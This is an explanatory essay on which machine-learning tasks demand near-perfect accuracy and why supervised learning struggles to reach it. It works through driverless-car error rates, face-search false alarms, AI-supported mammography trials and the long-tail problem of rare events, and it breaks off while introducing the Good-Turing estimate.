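# Which machine learning tasks require near-perfect accuracy, and why supervised learning struggles with them

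## Supervised learning, error rates and the argument in outline

Supervised learning is the most common method of machine learning. Engineers collect examples of a task together with the correct answers, and a computer adjusts a mathematical model until the model's outputs closely match those answers. The method is used in speech recognition, spam filtering and much of the software in driverless cars. A model that is right 99% of the time is good for many of these uses, but even 99.9% is too low for others, of which driving is the best studied. The people who build such systems disagree about whether supervised learning can reach the accuracy these tasks require.

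### How supervised learning works

To build a program that can tell from a photograph whether a traffic light is red, amber or green, developers might gather 100,000 photographs of traffic lights and pay people to record the colour in each. The photograph is the input, the colour is the label, and the pair is one training example. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that takes in pixels and outputs a colour. The numbers are random at first, so the outputs are useless. Training means repeatedly running examples through the formula, measuring how far each output is from its label, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the difference.

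Engineers call the size of that gap the loss, and what standard training minimises is the average loss over all the examples. In the notation of Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook, the average loss of a model f on n examples with inputs x₁ … xₙ and labels y₁ … yₙ is

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Every example carries the same small weight, 1/n. Suppose ten of the 100,000 photographs show unlit traffic lights on the back of a delivery lorry, and the model gets all ten wrong. Those failures add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate, so there is very little to gain in training by correcting them. Hardt and Recht explain that a count of wrong answers is computationally hard to minimise, so engineers usually minimise a smoother loss and hope that the count falls with it.

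A low average loss on the training photographs is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares training to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If enough poor archers try, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen. Training likewise selects one formula from a vast number of candidates, and that formula may fit the training examples only by chance. Engineers therefore keep some of the photographs out of training and count the model's mistakes on this test set.

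Even a properly run test depends on the assumption that future photographs will resemble the ones already collected. Statisticians state this more strictly, as the assumption that every example, old or new, is an independent draw from the same population. But populations change over time and differ from place to place. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of a collection of car pictures. Pictures from a short span of time satisfy the assumption, while pictures from several decades violate it, because car models have changed. Similarly, if the makers of a traffic-light program test it only on photographs from one city in one summer, they know its error rate only for that city in summer.

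Supervised learning has done very well on tasks where these problems matter little. Hardt and Recht point to dramatic gains in image recognition and to small devices that reliably recognise speech. When a phone mishears a word, its owner can type the word instead, and a wrong tag in a photo album does little harm. Spammers keep changing their messages, which breaks the assumption of a stable population, but the email provider can retrain its filter the next week, and until then users only have to delete a few advertisements. In each case a person notices the error and corrects it in seconds, and it doesn't affect the next input.

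### Error rates and nines

An error rate is the share of decisions that a model gets wrong. Engineers often count accuracy in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the error rate tenfold. The tolerable error rate is the highest rate at which a system is still acceptable for its use.

None of these figures means much without a unit. A spam filter that is 99.9% accurate makes one mistake every 25 days on an account that receives 40 messages a day. The traffic-light model, with the same accuracy, makes 36,000 decisions and 36 errors an hour in a car that checks its camera ten times a second. At 30 miles per hour, that is more than one error per mile.

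| Accuracy per decision | Errors per decision | Errors per hour | Errors per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (two nines) | 1 in 100 | 360 | 12 |
| 99.9% (three nines) | 1 in 1,000 | 36 | 1.2 |
| 99.9999% (six nines) | 1 in 1 million | 1 in about 28 hours | 1 in about 830 miles |
| 99.9999999% (nine nines) | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in about 28,000 hours | 1 in about 830,000 miles |

The conversion also hides how the errors are spread over time. Successive camera images are nearly identical, so errors tend to come in runs. Thirty-six wrong images in an hour could be isolated errors, which a program can remove by comparing each image with its neighbours, or a single stretch of under four seconds in which the car mistakes a red light for a green one. The rate per decision is the same in both cases, but the second could kill someone.

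### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

Naming a colour is only a small part of driving. Engineers can apply supervised learning to the whole task by recording human drivers and labelling each camera image with the path the driver took. This is called imitation learning, and it can be tested in two different ways.

In an open-loop test, engineers replay recordings and measure how closely the model's planned path matches the one the human drove. The model's output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the car. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one widely used driving benchmark, explains that closed-loop testing is more faithful because each scene in real driving follows from what the driver did before, including any mistakes. Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators for safety. Open-loop testing needs few resources and is repeatable,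 but according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same models very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for seven driving models that had undergone both. The open-loop measure was the distance between the planned path and the human's, and the closed-loop measure was a simulator's driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction (hitting a pedestrian halves the score). The rank correlation between the two was −0.36, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample this small. The model with the smallest distance error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score, about 38, while a model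 with an error of 0.92 had the best, about 66.

Part of the trouble is that scoring a model by its distance from the human's path penalises perfectly good alternatives, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out. In the same study, Wang and colleagues found that an open-loop score that checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress matched closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. However, one very cautious model came third on the open-loop score and fifth in the simulator, which penalises dawdling. Eight models is a small sample, and the figures come from other teams' papers. Whatever the score, the survey notes, an open-loop test examines the model in situations that a competent human driver got into, while a closed-loop test examines it in situations created by its own driving.

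### Where the claim comes from

In March 2020 Stefan Seltz-Axmacher closed Starsky Robotics, a driverless truck company that had raised about $21 million, and explained why in a long blog post. *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) quotes the post's central complaint, that supervised machine learning "doesn't live up to the hype" and is only "a sophisticated pattern-matching tool". Seltz-Axmacher argued that the hard part is handling uncommon situations, or edge cases. As a model improves, new edge cases to train it on become harder to find, and the data have to be more accurate. The industry had expected performance to improve exponentially, but instead the cost of improvement rose exponentially. He concluded that supervised learning follows an S-curve, in which progress is slow, then fast, then slow again.

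This account comes from an insider who is also a founder explaining a failure. Neither Crowe nor FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations* reports any measurements underlying the curve, and Seltz-Axmacher himself blamed the company's end mostly on timing, as investors were losing interest and the trucking business was in recession.

Two years later, Alyssa Vance's essay *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) asked why language and image models were advancing quickly while self-driving cars seemed to have stalled. Vance argued that researchers judge models by their average-case performance, whereas driving requires matching human performance in the worst case. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the best models reach about 99.9% accuracy. That leaves about ten errors in a test set of 10,000 images, a handful of which are ambiguous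 even to people, so researchers can't usefully design for or measure higher accuracy on such a test. In a reply to a reader, Vance granted that 99.9% is as good as perfect for some tasks, but insisted that it isn't for others, such as operating heavy machinery. Vance roughly estimated that human drivers' error rate is many orders of magnitude lower.

"Worst case" is used loosely here, since in computer science it normally means the single most unfavourable input. Vance's figure for drivers is a rate of fatal crashes per decision, which is also an average, but of a much rarer and more serious event. For this reason, one reader objected that accuracy at classifying images is not comparable to accuracy at avoiding catastrophe, because a driver who cannot make out what lies ahead can slow down. A more modest contrast still holds, which is that benchmarks count all errors equally, although errors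 on the road vary in severity.

Vance and Seltz-Axmacher also differ on how fast the cost of improvement grows. Vance says each additional nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort, so ten nines are hard but a patient company will reach them. If Seltz-Axmacher is right that the cost of each improvement grows exponentially, even a patient company may not.

Both texts are now dated. Seltz-Axmacher reported a consensus that self-driving cars were at least ten years off and expected investment to dry up. Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, claimed more than half a million driverless trips a week in eleven American cities. The forecast was bad, but that does not refute the reasoning behind it, which is worth stating in parts that can be tested separately.

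### The argument in six premises

Put together, and with one addition from research on imitation learning (premise 5), the case against supervised learning runs as follows.

1. Some tasks tolerate only very rare errors.
2. The errors that remain in a good model lie largely in rare situations. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Situations of this sort are each rare, but there are so many kinds of them that together they matter; engineers call them the long tail.
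3. Error falls slowly as the training data grow.
4. Some error does not fall at all with more of the same data. If the people who label the photographs mistake amber for red, another million photographs labelled in the same way will not help.
5. Acting on predictions can multiply small errors. A model trained on human driving compounds its errors once it leaves the situations that the human driver was in, as *LaWanle* (2026), a study of driving models that fail at simple turns, puts on record.
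6. Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate. On a test set of 10,000 images, a model that errs once in 100,000 and a model that errs once in a million will both most likely score 100%.

Conclusion: for such tasks, supervised learning alone does not suffice.

This argument is not a proof, and its strength depends on quantities that differ from task to task. Rare situations and slow learning make a low error rate expensive, but a rich enough company can pay for it. Errors that more data cannot remove prevent success only if they occur more often than the task can tolerate. Showing that a model is good enough is a separate difficulty, since a model could be good enough without anyone being able to show it.

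The argument also depends on the word "alone". The main counter-claim is that engineers can build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Suppose that a planning model proposes a dangerous path once in 1,000 decisions, and that a separate checker misses a dangerous path once in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in a million decisions, so two parts with three nines each make a system with six. Waymo describes a separate safety layer of this kind, which checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic law. Starsky used a different arrangement, in which trucks drove themselves on the highway and a person at a remote desk took over for the last miles. Several of Vance's readers made the same point about people. Drivers can correct most wrong decisions with the next one, and road and vehicle engineers have spent a century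 making mistakes less deadly, so the many nines of human driving are partly due to the roads and the cars.

Someone can accept both the argument and the counter-claim, and Waymo does. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. In these systems, one neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands, and engineers may train it by supervised learning, by trial and error, or by both. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are still betting on such systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in the answer, because a high safety bar protects its head start, and Axios considers the debate open.

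The calculation for the checker is weak because it assumes that the planner and the checker fail independently. If one in ten of the planner's dangerous paths has a cause that also makes the checker fail, such as a pedestrian whom none of the sensors picked up, then a dangerous path gets through at least once in 10,000 decisions, and most of the improvement from one in 1,000 to one in a million is lost.

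## What decides how accurate a system must be

The argument's first premise is that some tasks tolerate only very rare errors. To find out which tasks these are, it helps to start from the harm that errors do and work back to the error rate. The harm a system causes in a year is the number of decisions it makes, times its error rate, times the share of errors that nobody catches in time, times the average harm of an uncaught error. If people will accept a certain amount of harm a year and no more, the highest acceptable error rate follows:

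tolerable error rate = acceptable harm per year ÷ (decisions per year × share of errors not caught in time × harm per uncaught error)

Harm can be measured in deaths, dollars or wasted minutes, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same unit. A tenfold change in any of the four quantities on the right changes the required accuracy by one nine, such as from 99% to 99.9%.

### A film recommender and a fleet of cars

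Suppose a streaming service suggests 1,000 films a year to each subscriber, and a suggestion is an error if the subscriber would dislike the film. Most errors do no harm because the subscriber scrolls past them. Say the subscriber starts watching 5% of the bad suggestions, wastes 30 minutes on each, and will put up with ten wasted hours a year before canceling. The tolerable error rate is then 600 minutes ÷ (1,000 × 0.05 × 30 minutes), or 40%.

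Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 500 million miles. Suppose also that the public will accept them if they kill no more people per mile than ordinary American traffic does. That rate was 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, so the fleet could cause at most 5.5 deaths a year. At 100 decisions a mile, the fleet makes 50 billion decisions a year. Assume that 999 in 1,000 wrong decisions cause no harm, because the next decision corrects them or another driver brakes, and that one in 100 of the rest kills someone. The tolerable error rate is then 5.5 ÷ (50 billion × 0.001 × 0.01), or 0.000011. That is one wrong decision in about 90,000, or roughly five nines of accuracy.

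Apart from the death rate, these inputs are guesses, and the requirement for the cars is only as reliable as the guess that 999 errors in 1,000 are harmless. But the two requirements differ by a factor of about 36,000, so moderate changes to the guesses would not eliminate the difference.

### Stakes, volume, rescue and the baseline

The same fault can be trivial in one product and deadly in another. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives the example of speech software that understands a New Yorker but not someone from Appalachia. This is a nuisance on a telephone menu, but a similar failure in a car's vision system can kill someone.

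But high stakes alone do not mean that a task requires near-perfect accuracy. Imagine a program that proposes 1,000 molecules a year as possible medicines. A poisonous one that reached pharmacies might kill 100 people, which is far worse than a typical car crash. It would first have to pass laboratory tests, animal tests and several rounds of human trials, though. If these stop all but one in 10,000 of the dangerous molecules, and one death a year is acceptable, the program can have an error rate of up to 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.0001 × 100), or 10%, so 90% accuracy (one nine) is enough.

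The trials make the difference because they let someone notice an error while it can still be undone. A chemist can throw a bad molecule away, but a passenger who sees that the car has mistaken a red light for a green one probably has no time to do anything about it. The share of errors that people catch can also change even when the task doesn't. Cummings describes crashes in which Tesla drivers died while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, and one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. In each case a human was supposed to be watching the road and was not. A supervisor who has seen the system get everything right for months will probably catch fewer of its errors than one who sees it fail daily, so some of the benefit of a more accurate model can be lost.

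Higher volume makes the accuracy requirement stricter when people accept only a fixed total of errors. If the streaming service doubles its subscribers, it doubles the wasted evenings, but it also doubles the number of people willing to put up with them, so the requirement stays the same. The same goes for a car fleet that the public judges by deaths per mile. Vance's essay *Humans are very reliable agents* includes an example where volume does matter. McDonald's serves about 70 million customers a day, or about 25 billion a year. Vance assumed that about one story a year of an employee racially abusing a customer reaches the news, and that the press reports one such incident in ten. That makes ten incidents a year, so to match the staff, a language model taking orders would have to offend no more than one customer in 2.5 billion. When Vance worked on AI for the company's drive-throughs,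 the engineers did not let the language model generate any text, and people approved every line of dialogue in advance.

People usually judge acceptable harm against whatever the system replaces, but they disagree about what that is. One of Vance's readers thought that a driverless car should match a rested, attentive driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Another replied that the average would be the right standard if robots replaced all drivers. This reader added that a robotaxi first replaces a taxi driver, who is probably sober, although cheap robotaxis might also persuade drunk people not to drive. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, observes that we treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a person, and expects this to change with experience. Until it does, the acceptable harm for a driverless fleet is lower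 than the road statistics suggest.

The formula uses an average harm per uncaught error, which treats all errors as alike. A more exact version adds up the harm from each kind of error separately. A model with a high overall error rate can then be acceptable if its errors are of harmless kinds. A few severe errors can also make a model unacceptable even when its error rate is low. One of Vance's readers recalled, without giving a source, tests in which drivers steered more precisely on average with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because it was easier to give an extreme input by accident.

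### Thresholds in use

The death rate on American roads shows what the public tolerates, although nobody chose it as a target. It fell from 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives NHTSA's estimate for January to June 2026 as 1.02, with 16,750 deaths. The rate for all of 2026 will probably be higher, because the rate tends to rise after the winter. In 2014, for instance, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the fourth, according to a table in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). Because the rate has been falling from year to year, the standard a system must meet to match human drivers is slowly getting stricter.

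Under American and European guidance for large aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per flight hour). A catastrophic condition is one that would normally destroy the aircraft with everyone on board. The European text derives this limit in much the same way as the formula above. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, so all system faults together may cause about one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators then arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total equally among them, which gives each a limit of one in a billion hours.

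Industry has a similar scale in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. At its top level, SIL 4, the limit for a safety function that works continuously is between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion. For a function that acts only rarely, the limit is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 occasions. For cars, ISO 26262 assigns each hazard a level from A to D according to how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could still avoid harm. These factors are similar to stakes, volume and rescue. At level D, which typically covers faults such as a sudden loss of steering control, the usual target is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours.

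For comparison, at an average of 30 miles per hour, the American road death rate is one death in about three million hours of driving. The target for a level D function is about 33 times stricter. This makes sense because a car has many parts whose failure could kill, and most road deaths don't involve broken parts.

The hourly limits in both standards cover random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out. For software mistakes, the standards prescribe design and testing methods instead, because a program does not wear out, and a faulty one fails every time the same conditions recur. If a camera works perfectly but the model behind it mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, the hardware has not failed. ISO 26262 therefore does not require a pedestrian detector to be 99.999999% accurate. The limits do show how rarely people are willing to let a machine kill when nobody can step in.

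### How reliable are human drivers?

Vance's claim that drivers are many orders of magnitude more reliable than the best models rests on a simple calculation. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, one decision in 10 billion is fatal, which makes drivers 99.99999999% accurate (ten nines). The essay gives 99.999999999%, which is one nine too many, though the ratio it gives is correct. Vance applies the same method to cosmetic surgery. About one healthy patient in 300,000 dies, so if an operation involves 200 chances to make a fatal mistake, a surgeon gets all but one in 60 million of them right.

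The problem is that the calculation gives the share of decisions that end in a death, not the share that are wrong. A driver who drifts towards the next lane, notices and steers back has made a wrong decision that appears in no statistic. One of Vance's readers remembered reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to detect and fix it. Vance counts 40 million commercial flights a year and a handful of fatal crashes. The reader's figure is hearsay, but if it is right and a flight lasts two hours, pilots would make some 800 million errors a year, and almost none would lead to a fatal crash.

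Vance's figure is the tolerable error rate the formula gives if no error is caught and every error kills. For the imaginary fleet above, that rate is 5.5 ÷ 50 billion, or about one in nine billion. The earlier guesses, that one error in 1,000 goes uncaught and one in 100 of those is fatal, gave a rate of one in 90,000. Changing those two assumptions therefore raises the tolerable rate by five orders of magnitude. That nearly closes the gap Vance estimated between drivers and a very good model, which was also about five orders of magnitude. The model Vance used was a text generator from the AI safety group Redwood Research that was reliable about 99.997% of the time.

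The gap may still be real. Generating text is different from driving, and the guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. A more serious problem is that the share of errors that cause no harm applies to human errors on roads built for humans. A commenter on *Reliability is way more important than people realized*, a forum discussion, argues that people have shaped jobs to make human mistakes less fatal, and one of Vance's readers adds that machines make different mistakes. A person who misjudges a gap in traffic will usually look again and see it properly, but a model that fails to recognise an overturned lorry may keep failing in every image until the car hits it. If its errors persist like this, far more than one in 1,000 will go uncaught, and it will need a much lower error rate than a human driver to be equally safe.

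The number of decisions per mile also depends on what counts as a decision. If every camera check counts, as it did for the traffic-light model, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour makes 1,200 decisions a mile instead of 100. Its tolerable error rate per decision is then twelve times lower, although the car is just as safe. Deaths per mile do not depend on this choice, so they are the better figure for comparing drivers with machines.

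### Rare targets and false alarms

Some tasks need a very low error rate, even though each error is minor, because what they look for is so rare. Suppose a million travellers pass through an airport and ten of them are wanted by the police. A face-recognition program compares each traveller with photographs of those ten, never misses a wanted person, and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of everyone else. The program is 99.9% accurate, but it raises about 1,000 false alarms and only ten correct ones, so about 99% of the people it flags are not wanted.

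The general rule is

share of alarms that are true = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, meaning the share of people who really are targets, s is the share of targets that the program finds, and f is its false-alarm rate. When b is much smaller than f, false alarms swamp the true ones, however good s is. To make half the alarms true at this airport, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to one in 100,000.

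Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what officers do after each one. If an officer compares two photographs for ten seconds, checking all 1,000 takes less than three hours, and three nines are enough. If officers arrested everyone the program flagged, and the public would accept only one wrongful arrest per million travellers, the program would need six nines.

The length of the watch list matters too. If 0.1% of travellers set off a false alarm against a list of ten photographs, about one comparison in 10,000 gives a false match. With 10,000 photographs and the same settings, there would be an average of one false match per traveller, and if comparisons err independently, about 63% of travellers would set off at least one false alarm.

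Current programs do far better than this. NIST, the American standards institute, continually evaluates face search programs, comparing them at a setting that produces three false alarms per 1,000 searches. One of its standard tests searches a database of 1.6 million police photographs, so this rate comes to about one false alarm per 500 million comparisons. At this setting, the best programs miss well under 1% of the people who are in the database if the new photograph is also a posed police picture. They miss considerably more with images from self-service kiosks, where people look down or away from the camera.

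So models trained on labelled photographs have reached more than eight nines on one kind of error, which counts against any blanket claim that supervised learning cannot do so. But this case is favourable because the task is narrow, the pictures are alike, and the operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold and accepting more misses. The rate is also an average over different groups of people. A 2019 NIST study found that many programs' false-match rates differed between demographic groups by factors of ten to 100. At three false alarms per 1,000 searches, a million innocent travellers would still set off 3,000 false alarms.

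### Breast-cancer screening

The best trial so far of a model for breast cancer screening found benefits even though the model is far from perfect and the task seems to require near-perfect accuracy. A missed tumour can kill, and cancer is rare among the women who attend, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. England's programme performs about 2.1 million screens a year and prevents around 1,300 deaths, according to the UK government's *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*.

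In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the clinic recalls a woman for further tests if they find something suspicious. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

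Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, report the results.

| | With AI support | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

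Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. About 70% of the recalls in the AI group were false alarms. That would be intolerable if a recall led straight to surgery, but it leads to more imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which correct the error after some anxious days for the patient.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily a gain, since some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear. Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, counted 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65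 to 1.18). The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do, but the result does not establish a decrease.

They also found that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for double reading, and that both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. AI-supported screening still missed about one cancer in five, but it counts as a success because double reading missed more. The Swedish radiologists' detection rate was not unusually low. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites rates of only about 70% to 72% in the German programme, which also uses two readers.

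Without radiologists, the same kind of model would do much worse. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies of models working alone. The models detected 73.3% of cancers and correctly cleared 92.4% of healthy women. That is about the same share of cancers as the two Swedish radiologists found, but in a group the size of MASAI's it would mean some 4,000 false alarms instead of 765. The comparison is loose, because the women and the model settings differed, and Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of the pooled figures as very low. Accuracy varied so much between studies that they advise every screening programme to test a model locally before using it. They conclude that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort examinations, but not to replace the radiologist.

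MASAI was a single trial that tested one program in one region. When Ciurescu and colleagues combined it with two other prospective trials, the increase in cancers found shrank to 13%, with a confidence interval that includes no increase. EDITH, a much larger trial, should provide better evidence. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. According to the ISRCTN trial registry, it will compare ordinary double reading with two alternatives, in which AI either replaces the second reader or sorts the examinations.

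### Ten tasks compared

The table below applies the same factors to ten tasks. The last column repeats figures calculated earlier in this section, where available. The other entries are rough judgements, and the units differ, so the order is approximate.

| Task | Harm of an uncaught error | Volume | Does someone notice in time? | Can they undo it? | Baseline | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
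| Recommending films | Half an hour | Billions a year | Usually | Yes | Friends' tips | 4 in 10 suggestions |
| Reading mammograms with radiologists | Late diagnosis | Millions a year | Often | Partly | Two radiologists | About 1 in 4 cancers missed, 1.5% false alarms |
| Proposing drug molecules | Many deaths | Thousands a year | Almost always | Yes, before sale | Chemists' proposals | 1 in 10 molecules |
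| Dictation on a phone | A wrong word | Billions a year | Usually | Yes | Typing | A few in 100 words |
| Filtering spam | A lost message | Billions a year | Sometimes | Usually | Deleting by hand | About 1 in 1,000 genuine messages |
| Face search, officer checks each alarm | A short delay | Millions a year | Yes | Yes | Officers with photographs | 1 in 1,000 travellers |
| Driving without a human | Injury or death | Billions of decisions per fleet | Usually, by the next decision | Not after a crash | Human drivers | 1 in 90,000 decisions, or far fewer if errors persist |
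| Face search, arrest on every alarm | Wrongful arrest | Millions a year | Too late | Partly | Officers with photographs | 1 in 1 million travellers |
| Talking freely to restaurant customers | A racist insult | 25 billion a year | No | No | Restaurant staff | 1 in 2.5 billion customers |
| Controlling an airliner's flight | Hundreds of deaths | Tens of millions of flight hours a year | Rarely | Rarely | Existing aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure |

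## Rare events and the long tail

One wrong decision in 90,000 was acceptable for the imaginary fleet only because the next decision usually corrects the last one. The argument's second premise is that a good model's remaining errors lie largely in the long tail, in situations where that correction may not happen. Engineers call nearly all of these situations edge cases, but the term covers four different problems that need different remedies.

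### Four problems with one name

A class, or category that a model should recognise, is rare if it has few examples. In *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 4*, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng imagines an X-ray program trained on 100,000 images, few of which show a hernia. If 100 images show one, the program can miss them all and still be 99.9% accurate. More images of hernias would help, and hospitals can supply them.

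A combination of familiar things can be rare. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, then drive on. If the person is holding the pole up, the person is a road worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. More pictures of stop signs, poles and people won't teach a model the difference. No one can collect every combination either, because 20 features with two possible values each make about a million combinations.

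An input that is common in the world can still be unlike anything in the training data. Koopman's team tested a vision system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction sites. He therefore defines an edge case as something missing from the training data, even if it is common on the road.

Rare, serious outcomes can follow from situations that look ordinary. When a car follows a lorry too closely on a clear day, nothing unusual happens until the lorry brakes hard. Crash records alone are a poor guide to such situations. Liu and Feng (2022) point out in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a model also has to learn from near misses.

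### The fallen motorcyclist

In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who lead the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. If such a scene has a tiny probability p, and the model fails every time it occurs, the failure adds only about p to the average loss that training minimises.

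Suppose the scene occurs once per 100 million miles and the car makes ten wrong decisions in a row each time. At 100 decisions a mile, that is ten errors in ten billion decisions, or one in a billion.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of equally rare hazards like this one, and the model fails at all of them. Its error rate is then one in 100,000 decisions, which is better than the required one in 90,000. But it fails at a hazard every 10,000 miles, and if one such failure in 100 kills someone, the fleet causes a death every million miles, about 90 times the American rate. The earlier requirement is too lax here because the errors come in unbroken runs.

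Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that a car must be safe in every scenario, not just on average. That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. By the same figures, the fallen motorcyclist alone would account for one death in ten billion miles, so a regulator who counts deaths per mile could reasonably address other risks first.

A situation that is rare across a country can be routine in one place. American traffic law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Robotaxis seldom encounter such a bus overall, but those driving near a school encounter one every morning. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software fault that could make its cars slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive on. A national average does not show that the children on school bus routes bear nearly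 all of the risk.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are hard to learn for reasons beyond their low weight. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that most driving data contain very little information about the events that matter, and that the rest of the data obscure it.

The computer finds the direction of each small step in training, called the gradient, by averaging the corrections from a batch of examples. Suppose one video clip in a million shows a fallen rider, and ordinary clips contain no information about fallen riders. The corrections from ordinary clips then cancel out in the long run, but they leave a random remainder in any one batch.

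If all corrections are about equally large, a batch of n clips contains a useful signal of n ÷ 1,000,000 and noise of about √n. The signal equals the noise only when n reaches a trillion, and a batch that large includes a million clips of fallen riders. If someone could remove the ordinary clips beforehand, they would need to start with only a million clips, one of which shows a rider, for the signal to equal the noise.

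Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If the critical events have probability 10⁻ʳ, including the ordinary data makes the variance of the gradient (the square of the noise) at least 10ʳ times larger than it would be with the critical events alone. So when the critical events become ten times rarer, training needs at least ten times as much data. The problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

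The proof assumes that ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that corrections from ordinary and critical examples are about equally large. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is most plausible early in training, when the model's parameters are still close to random. A model that already drives well on ordinary roads should get smaller corrections from them, so rare failures ought to stand out more. Some noise remains, though, because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note, there are many acceptable ways to drive through a scene and a recording shows only one. A model trained to copy the recording keeps getting corrections for harmless differences. They use this noise to explain why error falls so slowly as data grow.

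Ng warns that multiplying the weight of very rare classes by 1,000 does not make up for their lack of examples, because it adds too much variance. With only ten pictures of hernias, the model would mistake accidental features of those ten patients for signs of the condition. Liu and Feng report that rebalancing methods can usually handle up to about 1,000 ordinary examples per rare one, but that the ratio often exceeds a million in safety-critical driving tasks.

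### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

Reweighting does nothing for a hazard that is absent from the data. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next case is of a kind never seen before. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) defines it as the sum of the probabilities of all the kinds missing from a sample.

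It may seem impossible to measure the probability of things nobody has seen. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, does so with a simple count:

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of cases seen

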